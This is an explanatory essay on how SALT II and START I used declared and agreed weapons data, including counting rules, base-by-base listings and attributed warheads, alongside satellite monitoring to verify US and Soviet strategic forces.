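# Declared weapons data in SALT II and START I, and how satellites were used to check them

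## Why satellite monitoring needs declared numbers

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit the nuclear weapons each could use against the other's homeland, first through the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and later through the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I). The talks led to an interim agreement in 1972 and a fuller treaty, SALT II, in 1979. The two governments signed START I in 1991. Under the SALT agreements, neither side sent inspectors to the other's missile bases, and each relied heavily on satellite photographs to learn what the other had. From 1979 on, the two governments also told each other in writing how many weapons they had. The reason for doing this is not obvious, since both already had satellites.

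### What the treaties counted

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies from a launcher on land, and a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) flies from a tube in a submarine's hull. *SALT II* (1979) set the range threshold for ICBMs at 5,500 kilometers, the shortest distance between the northeastern border of the continental United States and the northwestern border of the continental Soviet Union. Heavy bombers, such as the American B-52 and the Soviet Tupolev-95, were the other way to deliver a weapon over that distance. By the early 1970s the United States was also fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), warheads that travel on the same missile and then separate toward different targets.

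A launcher is what a missile is fired from, usually an underground silo for an ICBM and a tube for an SLBM. The SALT negotiators mostly counted launchers rather than missiles or warheads. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), an analysis for the Congressional Research Service, attributes this partly to what intelligence agencies could monitor. Silos don't move, and digging one disturbs a lot of ground. Paul Warnke, the chief American negotiator, told senators in November 1977 that the United States could determine how many fixed ICBM silos the Soviet Union had (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefings on SALT Negotiations*, 1978). Submarines are harder to follow at sea, but they are built in a small number of shipyards.

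Missiles are harder to monitor by satellite. An analyst can watch raw materials arrive at a factory and shifts change at its gate, but, as Lowenthal pointed out, nobody can tell what the factory makes without seeing the product leave or having someone inside. Warheads are even harder to count, because once a missile is in its silo, only a physical inspection can establish how many it carries. For example, the United States had tested the Minuteman III with up to seven warheads and said it deployed the missile with three, but no Soviet satellite could check that statement. Counting launchers avoided such disputes but left out spare missiles.

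### Satellites and the duties that protected them

"National technical means" is the treaties' phrase for a state's own monitoring systems, used without entering the other state's territory. These include radars and radio receivers, but satellites mattered most for counting launchers. Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University described how satellites were used in the Mershon Center's *SALT II: Verification* (1979), a paper for a mock Senate hearing. A satellite surveyed wide areas at moderate resolution and transmitted the pictures electronically. Analysts picked out places of interest, and a camera in a lower orbit took close-up photographs of them. Its film returned to earth in capsules that aircraft caught in mid-air. Milburn and Watman believed the newest cameras could at best resolve details of between six inches and a foot from a hundred miles up, though cloud and turbulence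 usually made the pictures worse.

With such pictures analysts could detect new silos under construction and keep count of submarines in the yards, but they could not photograph the inside of buildings. Milburn and Watman thought that infrared sensors would reveal "an extraordinary amount" of what went on indoors. They were outsiders arguing that the treaty was verifiable, which is reason for some caution about this claim, and they conceded that the nature of the indoor work might stay ambiguous.

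Satellite photography works only if the other side tolerates it. In Article V of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), each party agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification. An attack on a reconnaissance satellite would be the clearest breach. Each party also agreed not to use deliberate concealment measures that impede verification by those means. SALT II repeated both commitments.

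The duty not to conceal did not require either side to change its current practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul, so a shipyard that already worked under cover could continue to do so. This evidently worried the American delegation. On May 20, 1972, it made a unilateral statement, headed "Covered Facilities", that it considered Article V important for the fitting out and berthing of submarines. The Soviet side did not sign the statement. In SALT II the two governments went somewhat further and agreed not to put shelters over ICBM silos if the shelters would impede verification.

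Both duties only require a government to refrain from certain acts, so it can comply fully without ever telling the other side how many missiles it has.

### Monitoring and verification

American officials distinguished monitoring from verification, and the distinction helps explain the role of declared numbers. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Warnke directed, defined both terms in a February 1978 report to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Monitoring means that intelligence agencies collect data and assess what the other side is doing. Verification means judging, to the extent that national security requires, whether the other side is complying with the agreement. Lowenthal makes much the same distinction but counts the assessment of data as part of verification.

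The Agency added that the intelligence agencies would do most of this monitoring even without a treaty, and with many of the same uncertainties. That seems right. A photograph of sixty-one silos in a Siberian missile field would be just as clear with or without an agreement. But whether the sixty-first silo is grounds for complaint depends on the terms of the agreement and on what the Soviet government has said about that field, and a better camera can't provide either.

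### The 1972 agreement, which had no data table

The Interim Agreement shows how far two states could get without declared data, since it had no table of existing forces. In Article I the parties undertook not to start construction of additional fixed ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972, but the text doesn't state how many launchers already existed. Those figures appear only in the accompanying American commentary, which lists 1,054 operational ICBMs for the United States, with none under construction, and "an estimated 1,618" operational and under construction for the Soviet Union. The United States had counted its own missiles but only estimated the Soviet total, and five years later Warnke was still telling senators in a closed meeting that the Soviet side had had "approximately" 1,600.

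The delegations agreed that modernization would not enlarge silo launchers by more than 10 to 15 percent of their "present dimensions", but the agreement does not give those dimensions either. Each side had to measure the other's silos itself before it could tell whether they had grown.

The negotiators did set numbers for submarines. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations* covers talks in Moscow on May 25, 1972, the day before the signing, between Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security assistant, and a Soviet team under Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and Leonid Smirnov, a deputy chairman of the Council of Ministers. The two sides had already agreed that the Soviet force could reach 62 modern submarines and 950 launchers, but they had not agreed on its current size, which would set the starting level. Above that level, every new launcher had to replace an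 old one, so a high starting level would let the Soviet Union add submarines for a while without retiring anything.

Smirnov gave a figure of 48 modern submarines, which at 16 launchers each makes 768 launchers. Kissinger rejected it, as the United States believed there were 41 to 43 submarines. "If you like to say you have 48, that's your privilege," he told the Soviet side. He suggested leaving out the present number and requiring that older missiles be retired in return for the next submarine. In the end, the protocol to the agreement set a starting level of 740 launchers. According to Smirnov, the Americans had proposed that number, and he accepted it as covering all nuclear-powered submarines, including an older class that the Americans called H.

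The figure of 740 was probably not anyone's actual count. Kissinger's figures that day were 41 to 43 boats with 16 launchers each, plus some 30 missiles on the H class, for a total of roughly 690 to 720. The 30 comes from his estimate of 100 missiles on the H class and the diesel-powered G class together, less 70 on the G class. The Soviet figure for modern boats alone was 768. The protocol's 740 lay between the two totals and depended a good deal on what the Senate would accept.

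The Soviet side made a claim about its modern submarines that the Americans did not believe, and it agreed to some negotiated levels, but it did not supply an inventory. Smirnov accepted even the American class names only with a reservation, saying that the H class was included "if you classify our appropriate submarines as H". When Kissinger raised the 70 missiles on the G class, he told Gromyko that he did not have to confirm the figure.

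Still, the agreement seems to have been workable. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency claimed in 1978 that over five years the United States had shown it could verify compliance with the 1972 agreements with high confidence. The Agency was defending its own record and recommending the next treaty, but there is good reason to believe its claim about ICBMs, because Article I prohibits starting new silos. If a Soviet crew started digging one in 1974, that would break the agreement whether the country already had 1,500 silos or 1,700. To detect the violation, an analyst would need an earlier photograph of the same ground, but not a total count.

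A common ceiling, however, requires a total, because without one nobody can tell whether a state is above the ceiling or how much it must dismantle to get below it. By 1977 the two sides were negotiating such a ceiling. Asked for the numbers of strategic delivery vehicles (missile launchers and heavy bombers together), Warnke told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviet Union had "about 2,500" and the United States "a little under 2,100". Moments later, on his general counsel's advice, he raised the American figure to about 2,150, explaining that it depended on how many B-52s one counted.

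The chief American negotiator had difficulty determining the size of the American force because the total depended on decisions about what to count, such as whether to include bombers in storage. Two governments that want to compare totals have to make these decisions together, and writing down a table of numbers forces them to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1979 with an "agreed data base", which they were to keep up to date in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body where each could raise questions about the other's compliance.

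### Estimating a total and testing a statement

A declaration settles what counts, and it also changes the analyst's task. Suppose an American analyst finds a previously unnoticed Soviet silo a year after the Interim Agreement, raising the American estimate from 1,618 to 1,619. The silo may be new and illegal, or it may be an old one that earlier analysts missed. Because the Soviet Union never declared how many silos it had, the discovery contradicts no Soviet statement, and the United States has a complaint only if it can show that construction began after July 1, 1972.

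If the Soviet government had declared its silos as of that date and left this one out, then either the declaration was false or the silo was built later. In either case, the Soviet government would have to explain the discrepancy. The analyst could then raise a question about a single undeclared launcher without knowing the true total.

Satellites can disprove a declaration much more easily if it lists silos by location than if it gives only a national total. If a state has declared only a total of 1,618, one unfamiliar silo disproves nothing, because it may well be one of the 1,618. The analyst would have to find 1,619 separate silos. If the state has declared how many silos it has at each named place, a silo anywhere else disproves the declaration, even if the analyst has looked at only a tenth of the country. With either kind of declaration, finding every declared launcher doesn't show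 that there are no others.

Refuting a declaration also doesn't prove a violation, but under these treaties the difference matters less than it might seem. Lowenthal describes the Standing Consultative Commission as a place for raising and negotiating issues, with no verdict at the end. Milburn and Watman, in the Mershon Center paper, argue that the evidence need only be strong enough to make a government uneasy, and that the answer it gets when it asks is itself part of the evidence. A declaration lets that government ask a specific question, such as "Why is there a silo here, when your list has none?", which is harder to dismiss than a remark that American estimates have gone up.

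The same paper contains a calculation of how likely a violator is to be caught. A new weapon must pass through development, testing, production and deployment. If the other side has only an even chance of noticing it at each stage, the chance that it goes unnoticed at all four is one half to the fourth power, or about 6 percent. The calculation assumes that the four chances are independent, but they may not be, because a state that has learned to hide a factory has probably learned something about hiding a base. The calculation also concerns new types of weapon. An extra silo for a missile already in production skips development and testing, and with even odds at the two remaining stages, the chance of going unnoticed is 25 percent. A declaration makes it more likely that an analyst's observation can count against the other side, but it does not improve the odds of detection at any stage.

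Declarations are less useful if a state declares only what it believes the other side already knows. Such a declaration would match the existing photographs but tell the other side nothing new. Something similar came up in Moscow. General Secretary Brezhnev had given Kissinger a paper that listed 62 submarines and 950 launchers, and according to the Office of the Historian, Kissinger took these for the figures he had himself given to the Soviet ambassador. The parallel is imperfect because the figures were ceilings on future forces, not counts of existing ones. But a government that announces its estimate first makes it easier for the other to agree with it.

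This objection is stronger against treating a declaration as a source of information than against using it as a commitment. A government that wants to declare only what the other side knows must first guess what that is. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency listed Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring among the things a would-be cheater had to weigh. If the government underestimates what the other side knows, the other side will already have photographs showing that the declaration is false. If it guesses correctly, it must still hide every omitted launcher for as long as the agreement lasts, from satellites that may be better than those it had in mind when it drew up the list. If it manages to do so, the satellites will not reveal the omission.

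## The SALT II data memorandum of 1979

President Carter and General Secretary Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979. The heads of their delegations, Ralph Earle for the United States and Victor Karpov for the Soviet Union, also signed a memorandum with a table of forces, which the 1972 agreement had lacked. The American Presidency Project reproduces the short text in *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. In it, the two governments state that they have considered the data and agree that the listed numbers of weapons existed as of November 1, 1978.

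On the same day, Earle and Karpov each signed a statement for his own government alone, giving figures for June 18 in the same ten categories. The November figures are therefore agreed data, and the June figures declared data. The difference is probably due to timing, since each side had more than seven months to compare the other's November figures with its own intelligence but could hardly do so with figures for the day of the signing.

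| Category | US, Nov. 1, 1978 (agreed) | USSR, Nov. 1, 1978 (agreed) | US, June 18, 1979 (declared) | USSR, June 18, 1979 (declared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers of ICBMs | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Fixed launchers of ICBMs | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers of ICBMs equipped with MIRVs | 550 | 576 | 550 | 608 |
| Launchers of SLBMs | 656 | 950 | 656 | 950 |
| Launchers of SLBMs equipped with MIRVs | 496 | 128 | 496 | 144 |
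| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 | 573 | 156 |
| Heavy bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range over 600 km | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Heavy bombers equipped only for ASBMs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ASBMs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ASBMs equipped with MIRVs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ASBM is an air-to-surface ballistic missile, which an aircraft carries and releases. Neither side had any. The other rows overlap, so a country's total is the sum of its ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers.

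The top two rows would differ only if a country had mobile ICBM launchers, and according to these figures neither did. The United States was less sure that it could verify a Soviet declaration of zero mobile launchers in the future. A Soviet ICBM that the Americans called the SS-16 appeared to share components with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that the treaty didn't limit. According to a Federation of American Scientists history of the treaty, which gives the American government's view, analysts would have found it very difficult to tell deployments of the two missiles apart. The negotiators therefore banned the production, testing and deployment of the SS-16.

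### What changed between November and June

Neither government explained the changes in its figures. The Soviet Union still had 1,398 ICBM launchers in June, but 32 more of them were for missiles with MIRVs, so it had almost certainly converted, or begun to convert, 32 existing silos. Under Article VI, a silo joined the MIRV count as soon as the work on it definitely indicated such a conversion, so some of the 32 may not yet have been ready to launch a missile.

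The number of Soviet SLBM launchers for MIRVed missiles rose from 128 to 144, or from eight submarines to nine at 16 tubes each. The total number of SLBM launchers stayed at 950, the ceiling the two sides had set in 1972. The table doesn't show whether a shipyard had refitted an older submarine or a new one had joined the fleet while the navy retired 16 older launchers.

The American count of heavy bombers fell by one, to 573. A bomber was counted until it was gone or had been altered under agreed procedures, so either a crash or a scrapping could explain the change. Three of the 573 were now equipped for long-range cruise missiles.

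In November 1977 Warnke had estimated the Soviet total at "about 2,500", and the Soviet figures in the table add up to 2,504. His revised figure for the United States, about 2,150, was 134 below the total in the memorandum. The most likely explanation is the B-52s in storage, whose status had troubled him at the time. Article VI settled their status by including arms "in reserve, in storage, or mothballed".

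The Soviet ICBM figure is also plausible. In 1972 the United States had estimated 1,618 launchers, operational and under construction, which is 220 more than the Soviet Union reported for 1978. The 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union to increase its submarine launchers from 740 to 950 over the same years if it retired 210 older launchers, which would explain most of the decrease.

### Who would have had to dismantle what

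SALT II set one ceiling for all strategic launchers and bombers, and three lower ones for weapons with MIRVs or long-range cruise missiles. The overall ceiling was to be 2,400 when the treaty entered into force and 2,250 from January 1, 1981.

For November 1978 the sums are:

- Soviet Union: 1,398 + 950 + 156 = 2,504
- United States: 1,054 + 656 + 574 = 2,284

The Soviet Union was 104 above the 2,400 ceiling, while the United States was 116 below it. Both were above 2,250, the Soviet Union by 254 and the United States by 34. The American excess fell to 33 in June, when the United States had one bomber fewer.

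Article XI set the schedule for eliminating weapons above the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union would have had to start on its 104 excess weapons on the day the treaty entered into force, and finish with bombers within three months, ICBM launchers within four and SLBM launchers within six. The United States would have had nothing to eliminate at that stage. During 1981 the Soviet Union would have had to eliminate another 150 weapons, and the United States its 33 or 34.

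Each government could choose which weapons to give up. The Soviet Union could have met the 2,400 ceiling by destroying 104 old silos, or by retiring eight bombers and six submarines with 16 tubes each. The United States could probably have met its whole obligation by giving up bombers it no longer flew, because the count included those in storage.

Warnke's estimate of "about 2,500" was precise enough to show that the Soviet Union had roughly a hundred launchers and bombers too many, but not whether it had to destroy 90 of them or 110. The agreed figures settled that, and every launcher missing from them would have been one fewer to destroy. The memorandum required the two sides to update the November figures when the treaty entered into force.

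The MIRV ceilings worked differently, because both countries were still below them. On the June figures the position was as follows.

| Weapons under the ceiling | Ceiling | US | USSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 608 |
| Launchers of all MIRVed missiles, and MIRVed ASBMs | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| The same, plus heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |

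Neither side had to dismantle anything to meet these limits, so the baseline determined how much each could add. The Soviet Union, for example, could still convert 212 silos for MIRVed ICBMs.

### Counting by type

A figure such as 608 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs is a count of launchers by type. The negotiators used this method because nobody could have verified from orbit how many missiles carried several warheads each. The counting rules appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), which prints the agreed interpretations under each article.

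If a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the country had also tested it with a single warhead. If any launcher of a given type had held or fired a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted toward the MIRV ceilings, except those for testing and training.

An analyst could therefore classify a silo without knowing what was inside it, as long as he could recognize the type of silo and knew whether the type of missile it was built for had ever flown with MIRVs. Radars and radio receivers could follow the test flights. The two sides also agreed not to deny each other telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends back during a test, when doing so would impede verification. Classifying silos this way made the figures easier to check, but it could overstate the number of missiles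 that actually carried MIRVs.

SALT II also required both sides to identify their missiles. In 1972 Smirnov would accept American names for Soviet submarines only with a reservation. The 1979 treaty lists the Soviet MIRVed missiles under Soviet designations (the RS-16, RS-18 and RS-20 ICBMs and the RSM-50 SLBM) and matches Soviet and American names for heavy bombers, such as the Tupolev-95, which the Americans called the Bear.

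A special rule counted all ICBM launchers in two missile areas in Soviet Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, toward the MIRV ceilings. The treaty does not give the reason or the number of launchers. The general rule would already have covered these silos if they had all plainly been of a MIRV type. Presumably some held single-warhead missiles, or the Soviet side claimed that they did, and American analysts could not tell them from the others. On that reading, the Soviet Union accepted a higher count because it could not show from the outside that a lower one was right. The 608 would then include every silo in the two areas, whatever missile it held.

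The negotiators tried to prevent the same difficulty elsewhere. Launchers for MIRVed missiles that either side built or converted after the treaty entered into force had to look different on the outside from launchers for other missiles. Programs already under way were exempt.

If type counting had applied without exceptions, all 573 American bombers would have counted as cruise missile carriers, although only three were equipped for long-range cruise missiles in June 1979. The United States would then have had 1,619 weapons counted against a ceiling of 1,320. The treaty avoided this by excluding B-52s without cruise missiles from that count, as long as their exteriors were visibly different from those of B-52s with cruise missiles.

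An aircraft could leave the heavy bomber category altogether only if it had "functionally related observable differences", the treaty's term for visible features indicating that it cannot do a heavy bomber's job. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, the Soviet Union was to give such features to 31 Myasishchev aircraft it used as tankers. The Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine plane, counted as a different type in its existing form. The table gives only a single figure for Soviet heavy bombers, 156, so a reader cannot tell whether it includes the tankers.

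The United States also benefited from an exception. The two sides agreed not to count 177 old launchers for its Atlas and Titan I missiles, which were out of use and partly dismantled. Counting them would have raised the American total for November to 2,461, or 61 above the 2,400 ceiling, and the United States too would have had to start dismantling as soon as the treaty entered into force.

### The Backfire bomber

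The largest dispute about what to count was over the Soviet Tu-22M bomber, which the Americans called the Backfire. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the delegations had argued since 1975 about whether it was a heavy bomber and so counted toward the 2,400 ceiling. In March 1977 the United States made two alternative proposals, one of which would have left the question to a later treaty, but the Soviet Union rejected both.

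In the end, the table did not include the Backfire. On June 16, 1979, two days before the signing, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that the Backfire was a medium-range bomber. In the statement, which the American Presidency Project prints in full, the Soviet Union said it did not intend to give the plane intercontinental range by increasing its radius of action or refueling it in flight, and would not raise production above "the present rate". The statement did not give that rate, but Brezhnev confirmed that it would not exceed 30 aircraft a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering into the agreement on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential.

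This arrangement limited the growth of the Backfire force without establishing its size. At 30 a year, the Soviet Union could have built nearly 200 more by the end of 1985, when the treaty was due to expire, in addition to those it already had, whose number it did not declare in the table or the statement. If the Backfire had counted as a heavy bomber, each one already in service would have raised the Soviet total above 2,504 and forced the Soviet Union to give up one more weapon. American analysts could still count Backfires at airfields from year to year, but they had no Soviet figure to compare with their count.

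### Plans for keeping the table current

The November figures for MIRVed launchers were already out of date by the day of the signing. The two governments had planned for this in Article XVII, which made the Standing Consultative Commission responsible for maintaining the data base. Under an agreed statement, the parties would "notify each other of and consider changes" in the same ten categories at each regular session.

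The word "consider" suggests that both sides were meant to agree on each update, as they had on the original table, since the other side could question a new number before it became part of the agreed data. The article has no provision for a session that ends without agreement.

Article XVII also required each side to report, at least twice a year, on the weapons it had dismantled, converted or replaced and on work still in progress. Either side could volunteer further information to build confidence in its compliance. Each side also had to tell the other if it put a new type of MIRVed missile on a submarine, because under the type rule a new designation could move a whole group of launchers into the MIRV count.

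The Soviet Union had added 32 silos to its MIRV count in seven and a half months. At that pace, it could have converted about 25 between the twice-yearly sessions, and the Americans would have had only their satellites to detect the conversions until the next session.

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on June 22, 1979. On January 3, 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, which it never approved. The Soviet Union did not ratify it either (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II*, 2022). Because the treaty never entered into force, the data update required at that point never fell due.

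Carter and Brezhnev nonetheless promised in 1980 to respect the treaty's limits, and President Reagan made a similar commitment in 1982. Reagan declared in 1984 and 1985 that the Soviet Union had broken its promise, and in May 1986 he abandoned the SALT limits as a standard for American forces. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's conclusion that both states honored the terms until 1986 is therefore too simple.

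It is uncertain whether the two sides exchanged any further figures in those years. The statements of June 18, 1979 contain the last figures in the treaty documents, and the Federation of American Scientists says only that the parties had agreed to regular updates. The promises of restraint concerned the forces themselves, so the two sides could have kept them without exchanging data. They could have exchanged figures confidentially in the Standing Consultative Commission, but there is no good evidence that they did.

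### Why the Soviet Union gave figures

In 1972 the Soviet side gave a figure for its submarines as a bargaining claim and otherwise let the Americans do the counting, but in 1979 Karpov signed an inventory of Soviet weapons. The reasons for this change are not well documented, though the structure of the new treaty must have contributed. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and President Ford had agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 for all delivery vehicles and 1,320 for MIRVed systems, and equal ceilings, unlike the 1972 freeze, required a total for each side.

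Judging by Earle's recollections, it was hard to obtain anything from the Soviet delegation. He had worked on the talks since they began in November 1972 and, according to the Office of the Historian, became chief of the American delegation in September 1978, two months before the date of the agreed figures. In the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training interview *Ambassador Ralph Earle, II* (1998), he described plenary meetings at which the two sides read prepared statements to each other, often on different subjects. When he and Warnke tried to start a discussion at the table, Karpov, then the second man in the Soviet delegation, asked Earle privately to stop because it made the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, nervous.

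Semenov brought folded notes even to private meetings and read out his answers. Earle once opened such a meeting by accepting a Soviet proposal, but Semenov still found the relevant note and read him the arguments for accepting it. The Americans proposed separate panels on verification and definitions, but the Soviets did not want them, and a single drafting group did all the detailed work. Earle and Karpov did not start setting agendas and meeting constantly to work through them until the last six months of the talks.

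These are one American's memories from more than a decade later, and he was describing the talks in general. But the Soviet delegation depended so heavily on its instructions that the decision to release a weapons inventory almost certainly came from Moscow.

The disclosure may have been a smaller concession by Moscow than it seems. The Soviet total was so close to Warnke's estimate that the United States probably learned little from the table. The Federation of American Scientists states that the United States "did not require (and did not rely upon)" the data for verification. It says the data base was meant to ensure that both parties applied the treaty in the same way. This is an official position, and American officials defending a treaty had an interest in showing that they did not depend on Soviet honesty, but the closeness of the two totals supports it. The United States did gain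 a Soviet signature on a count that it had previously made alone.

### What the table left out

All the figures are national totals. The treaty names the main ICBM test ranges, such as Tyura-Tam in the Soviet Union and Cape Canaveral in the United States, and it specifically mentions Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, but neither side listed its missile bases, bomber airfields or submarine ports. Finding a single unfamiliar silo therefore could not prove the Soviet figure wrong.

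The totals also do not show differences between weapons. The table gives SLBM launchers but not submarines, and it does not list the largest missiles, the heavy ICBMs, separately, even though the treaty prohibited converting other silos to hold them. It also omits test and training launchers. The two sides agreed not to increase the number of these launchers by 15 percent or more, but they never recorded the starting number.

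The memorandum also omits missiles outside launchers. Article IV of the treaty barred each side from supplying its ICBM bases with more missiles than they needed for normal deployment, maintenance, training and replacement. But it set no number, and neither government declared how many missiles it had.

Technical data would have helped with several other limits. Neither side could enlarge a silo's internal volume by more than 32 percent over its original size, but the memorandum contains no original dimensions. The figure probably derives from the 15 percent limit of 1972, since widening a cylinder by 15 percent increases its volume by about 32 percent (1.15 squared is about 1.32). The treaty also defined a heavy ICBM as one exceeding the heaviest existing light ICBM in launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them), without giving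 either weight. Each side had to estimate these values from its own intelligence. Under START I, the two governments exchanged data on the performance of their weapons and on bases and production sites. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that they had to do so every six months.

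## What START I declared, base by base

George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I in Moscow on July 31, 1991. Their governments had already exchanged the treaty's data in a memorandum of understanding far longer than the SALT II table, which recorded ten national totals for each side. The START memorandum listed the missiles, launchers and bombers at each base. It also covered much that SALT II had left out, such as missiles in storage and the dimensions of each missile type.

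The figures describe the two forces as of September 1, 1990. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the American government's commentary on the document, the two sides agreed on this date in late 1990 to give each other time to study the data before the signing. American officials thought it especially significant that the data covered much of what supports a strategic force, including places inspectors would have no right to visit.

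### Four sections and ten annexes

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Section I | Number of warheads each type of missile or bomber counts as carrying, and throw-weight of each type of missile |
| Section II | National totals under the treaty's main limits |
| Section III | Missiles that count as carrying fewer warheads than before, by base |
| Section IV | Totals under other limits, such as the one on test launchers |
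| Annex A | ICBMs and their launchers, by base |
| Annex B | SLBMs and their launchers, by base |
| Annex C | Heavy bombers and former heavy bombers, by base |
| Annex D | ICBMs and SLBMs at space launch sites |
| Annex E | Facilities no longer subject to the treaty (empty at signature) |
| Annex F | Technical data on missiles and mobile launchers |
| Annex G | Technical data on heavy bombers |
| Annex H | Technical data on long-range nuclear cruise missiles |
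| Annex I | Other lists, including missiles on static display and the names each side used for the other's weapons |
| Annex J | Rules for coordinates, site diagrams, photographs and measurements |

The totals in Section II are sums of the entries in Annexes A, B and C, so neither government could change a national total without changing the entry for at least one base.

The two sides also agreed on what an empty entry meant. "NONE" meant that a country currently had no such item or facility. A dash meant that the category did not apply to that country, and a blank meant that the data did not exist yet but the country would supply them once they did. The distinction has some practical value because a single photograph can disprove "NONE" but not a blank.

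### From one base to the national total

Kostroma, northeast of Moscow, was a base for the RS-22, a ten-warhead ICBM that the Americans called the SS-24. One version of this missile traveled on railcars and could be fired from them. A research center at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology described the Russian force of mid-1997 in the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies' *Nuclear Arms Reduction*. With its figures, the route from Kostroma to the treaty limit is as follows:

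1. Kostroma had 12 rail-mobile missiles, which belong in Annex A under that base.
2. The bases near Krasnoyarsk and Perm had 12 each, making a total of 36.
3. Under Section I each missile counts as 10 warheads, so the 36 missiles count as 360.
4. Russia also had 360 single-warhead missiles on trucks, which brings the total for mobile ICBMs to 720 warheads. The limit was 1,100.

Kostroma's missiles also counted toward the broader limits, adding 12 to the total of deployed missiles and bombers (limit 1,600) and 120 to the total of warheads (limit 6,000).

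In September 1990 the Soviet Union had 33 of these rail-mobile missiles, three fewer than Russia had in 1997. If the same three bases held all of them, at least one base had fewer than 12.

If an American analyst had found a thirteenth launcher at Kostroma in 1997, it would have contradicted the entry for that base. The analyst would not have had to count launchers anywhere else, as they would have under SALT II. The extra launcher would not have put Russia over the limit for mobile missiles, because Russia was 380 warheads below it.

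A photograph of an empty silo did not show an error in the declared data, because START I counted each deployed launcher as containing a missile. If a crew removed an ICBM and did not install another, the missile still counted as being in its launcher as long as it remained at the base. *Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms (START I)*, an edition of the treaty and its later agreements from the human rights organization Equipo Nizkor, gives these rules in Article III.

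The entries became somewhat more detailed after the treaty entered into force. One understanding from the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, collected in the US State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements*, added the designation of each rail-mobile parking site to Annex A.

### Declared figures and agreed values

In 1979 the two governments jointly confirmed the figures for November 1978, but in START I each declared its own figures without confirming the other's. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, listing data in the memorandum "does not constitute agreement on such data, unless specifically noted". Each side remained free to dispute the other's figures at any time.

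The American government did not want to agree to the Soviet figure for a base, because Soviet diplomats could then have said the question was closed if the United States later found an extra launcher in old photographs.

The change probably had practical reasons too. The two governments agreed on ten totals in 1979, but agreeing on figures for every missile base, storage site and airfield in two large countries would have been much harder. START I also let each side send inspectors, and it made little sense to certify a figure before checking it. SALT II had no inspections, so a joint signature was the most either side could get.

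No figure for a base was ever settled, because either side could keep a question open for years, even without good grounds. This drawback mattered less than it would have under SALT II, because START I required each side to report changes and update its data, so a newer figure would soon replace a disputed one.

The initial values in Section I were an exception, because both sides agreed on the number of warheads and the throw-weight for existing types of missile. The memorandum records throw-weight to the nearest 50 kilograms. These values are part of the counting method. If the two governments had used different warhead numbers for the same missile, they could have agreed on how many missiles existed and still disagreed about whether the owner had complied.

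Although individual figures were open to dispute, the memorandum was an integral part of the treaty, and a state that supplied false data would have broken a legal obligation. The two sides could change the memorandum through the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, without a formal amendment, as long as the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations.

### How many warheads a missile counted as

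START I limited warheads, but satellites could not count them, so the treaty attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. This "attributed" number may differ from the number a missile actually carries.

Each missile of an existing type counted as carrying the number of warheads given in Section I. For the Minuteman III that number was three, although the United States had tested it with up to seven. The 500 Minuteman IIIs in the 1990 data therefore counted as 1,500 warheads, compared with 3,500 if each had counted as seven.

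New types came under a stricter rule. A new type would count as carrying the largest number of warheads with which its owner had tested it, including any that the missile went through the motions of releasing without actually doing so. For many new missiles there was also a minimum, which depended on throw-weight:

minimum = the largest whole number below (0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type)

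A hypothetical missile with a throw-weight of 1,200 kilograms and a 100-kilogram warhead would count as carrying at least four warheads, even if its owner had tested it with only one. Forty percent of its throw-weight is 480 kilograms, the weight of 4.8 warheads, which is rounded down to four. Without this minimum, a country could have tested a large missile with a single warhead and added more in a crisis.

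A country could also reduce the number of warheads attributed to an existing missile type, which negotiators called downloading. The Soviet Union downloaded its SS-N-18 submarine missile from seven warheads to three. With 224 of these missiles deployed, this cut the Soviet total by 896. Each side could download no more than 1,250 warheads at any one time.

Downloading is hard to verify because a missile with three warheads looks the same from outside as one with seven. START I addressed this partly by requiring all ICBMs of one type at a base to have the same attributed number of warheads. The same rule applied to submarine missiles of one type at all bases on the same ocean. Inspectors who visited a base would then know how many warheads to expect on every missile of a given type. If a country removed more than two warheads from a missile, it also had to destroy the platform that held them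 and fit a new one.

The heavy SS-18 was the only missile whose values could never change. Each counted as ten warheads, so the limits of 154 heavy ICBMs and 1,540 warheads on heavy ICBMs were equivalent.

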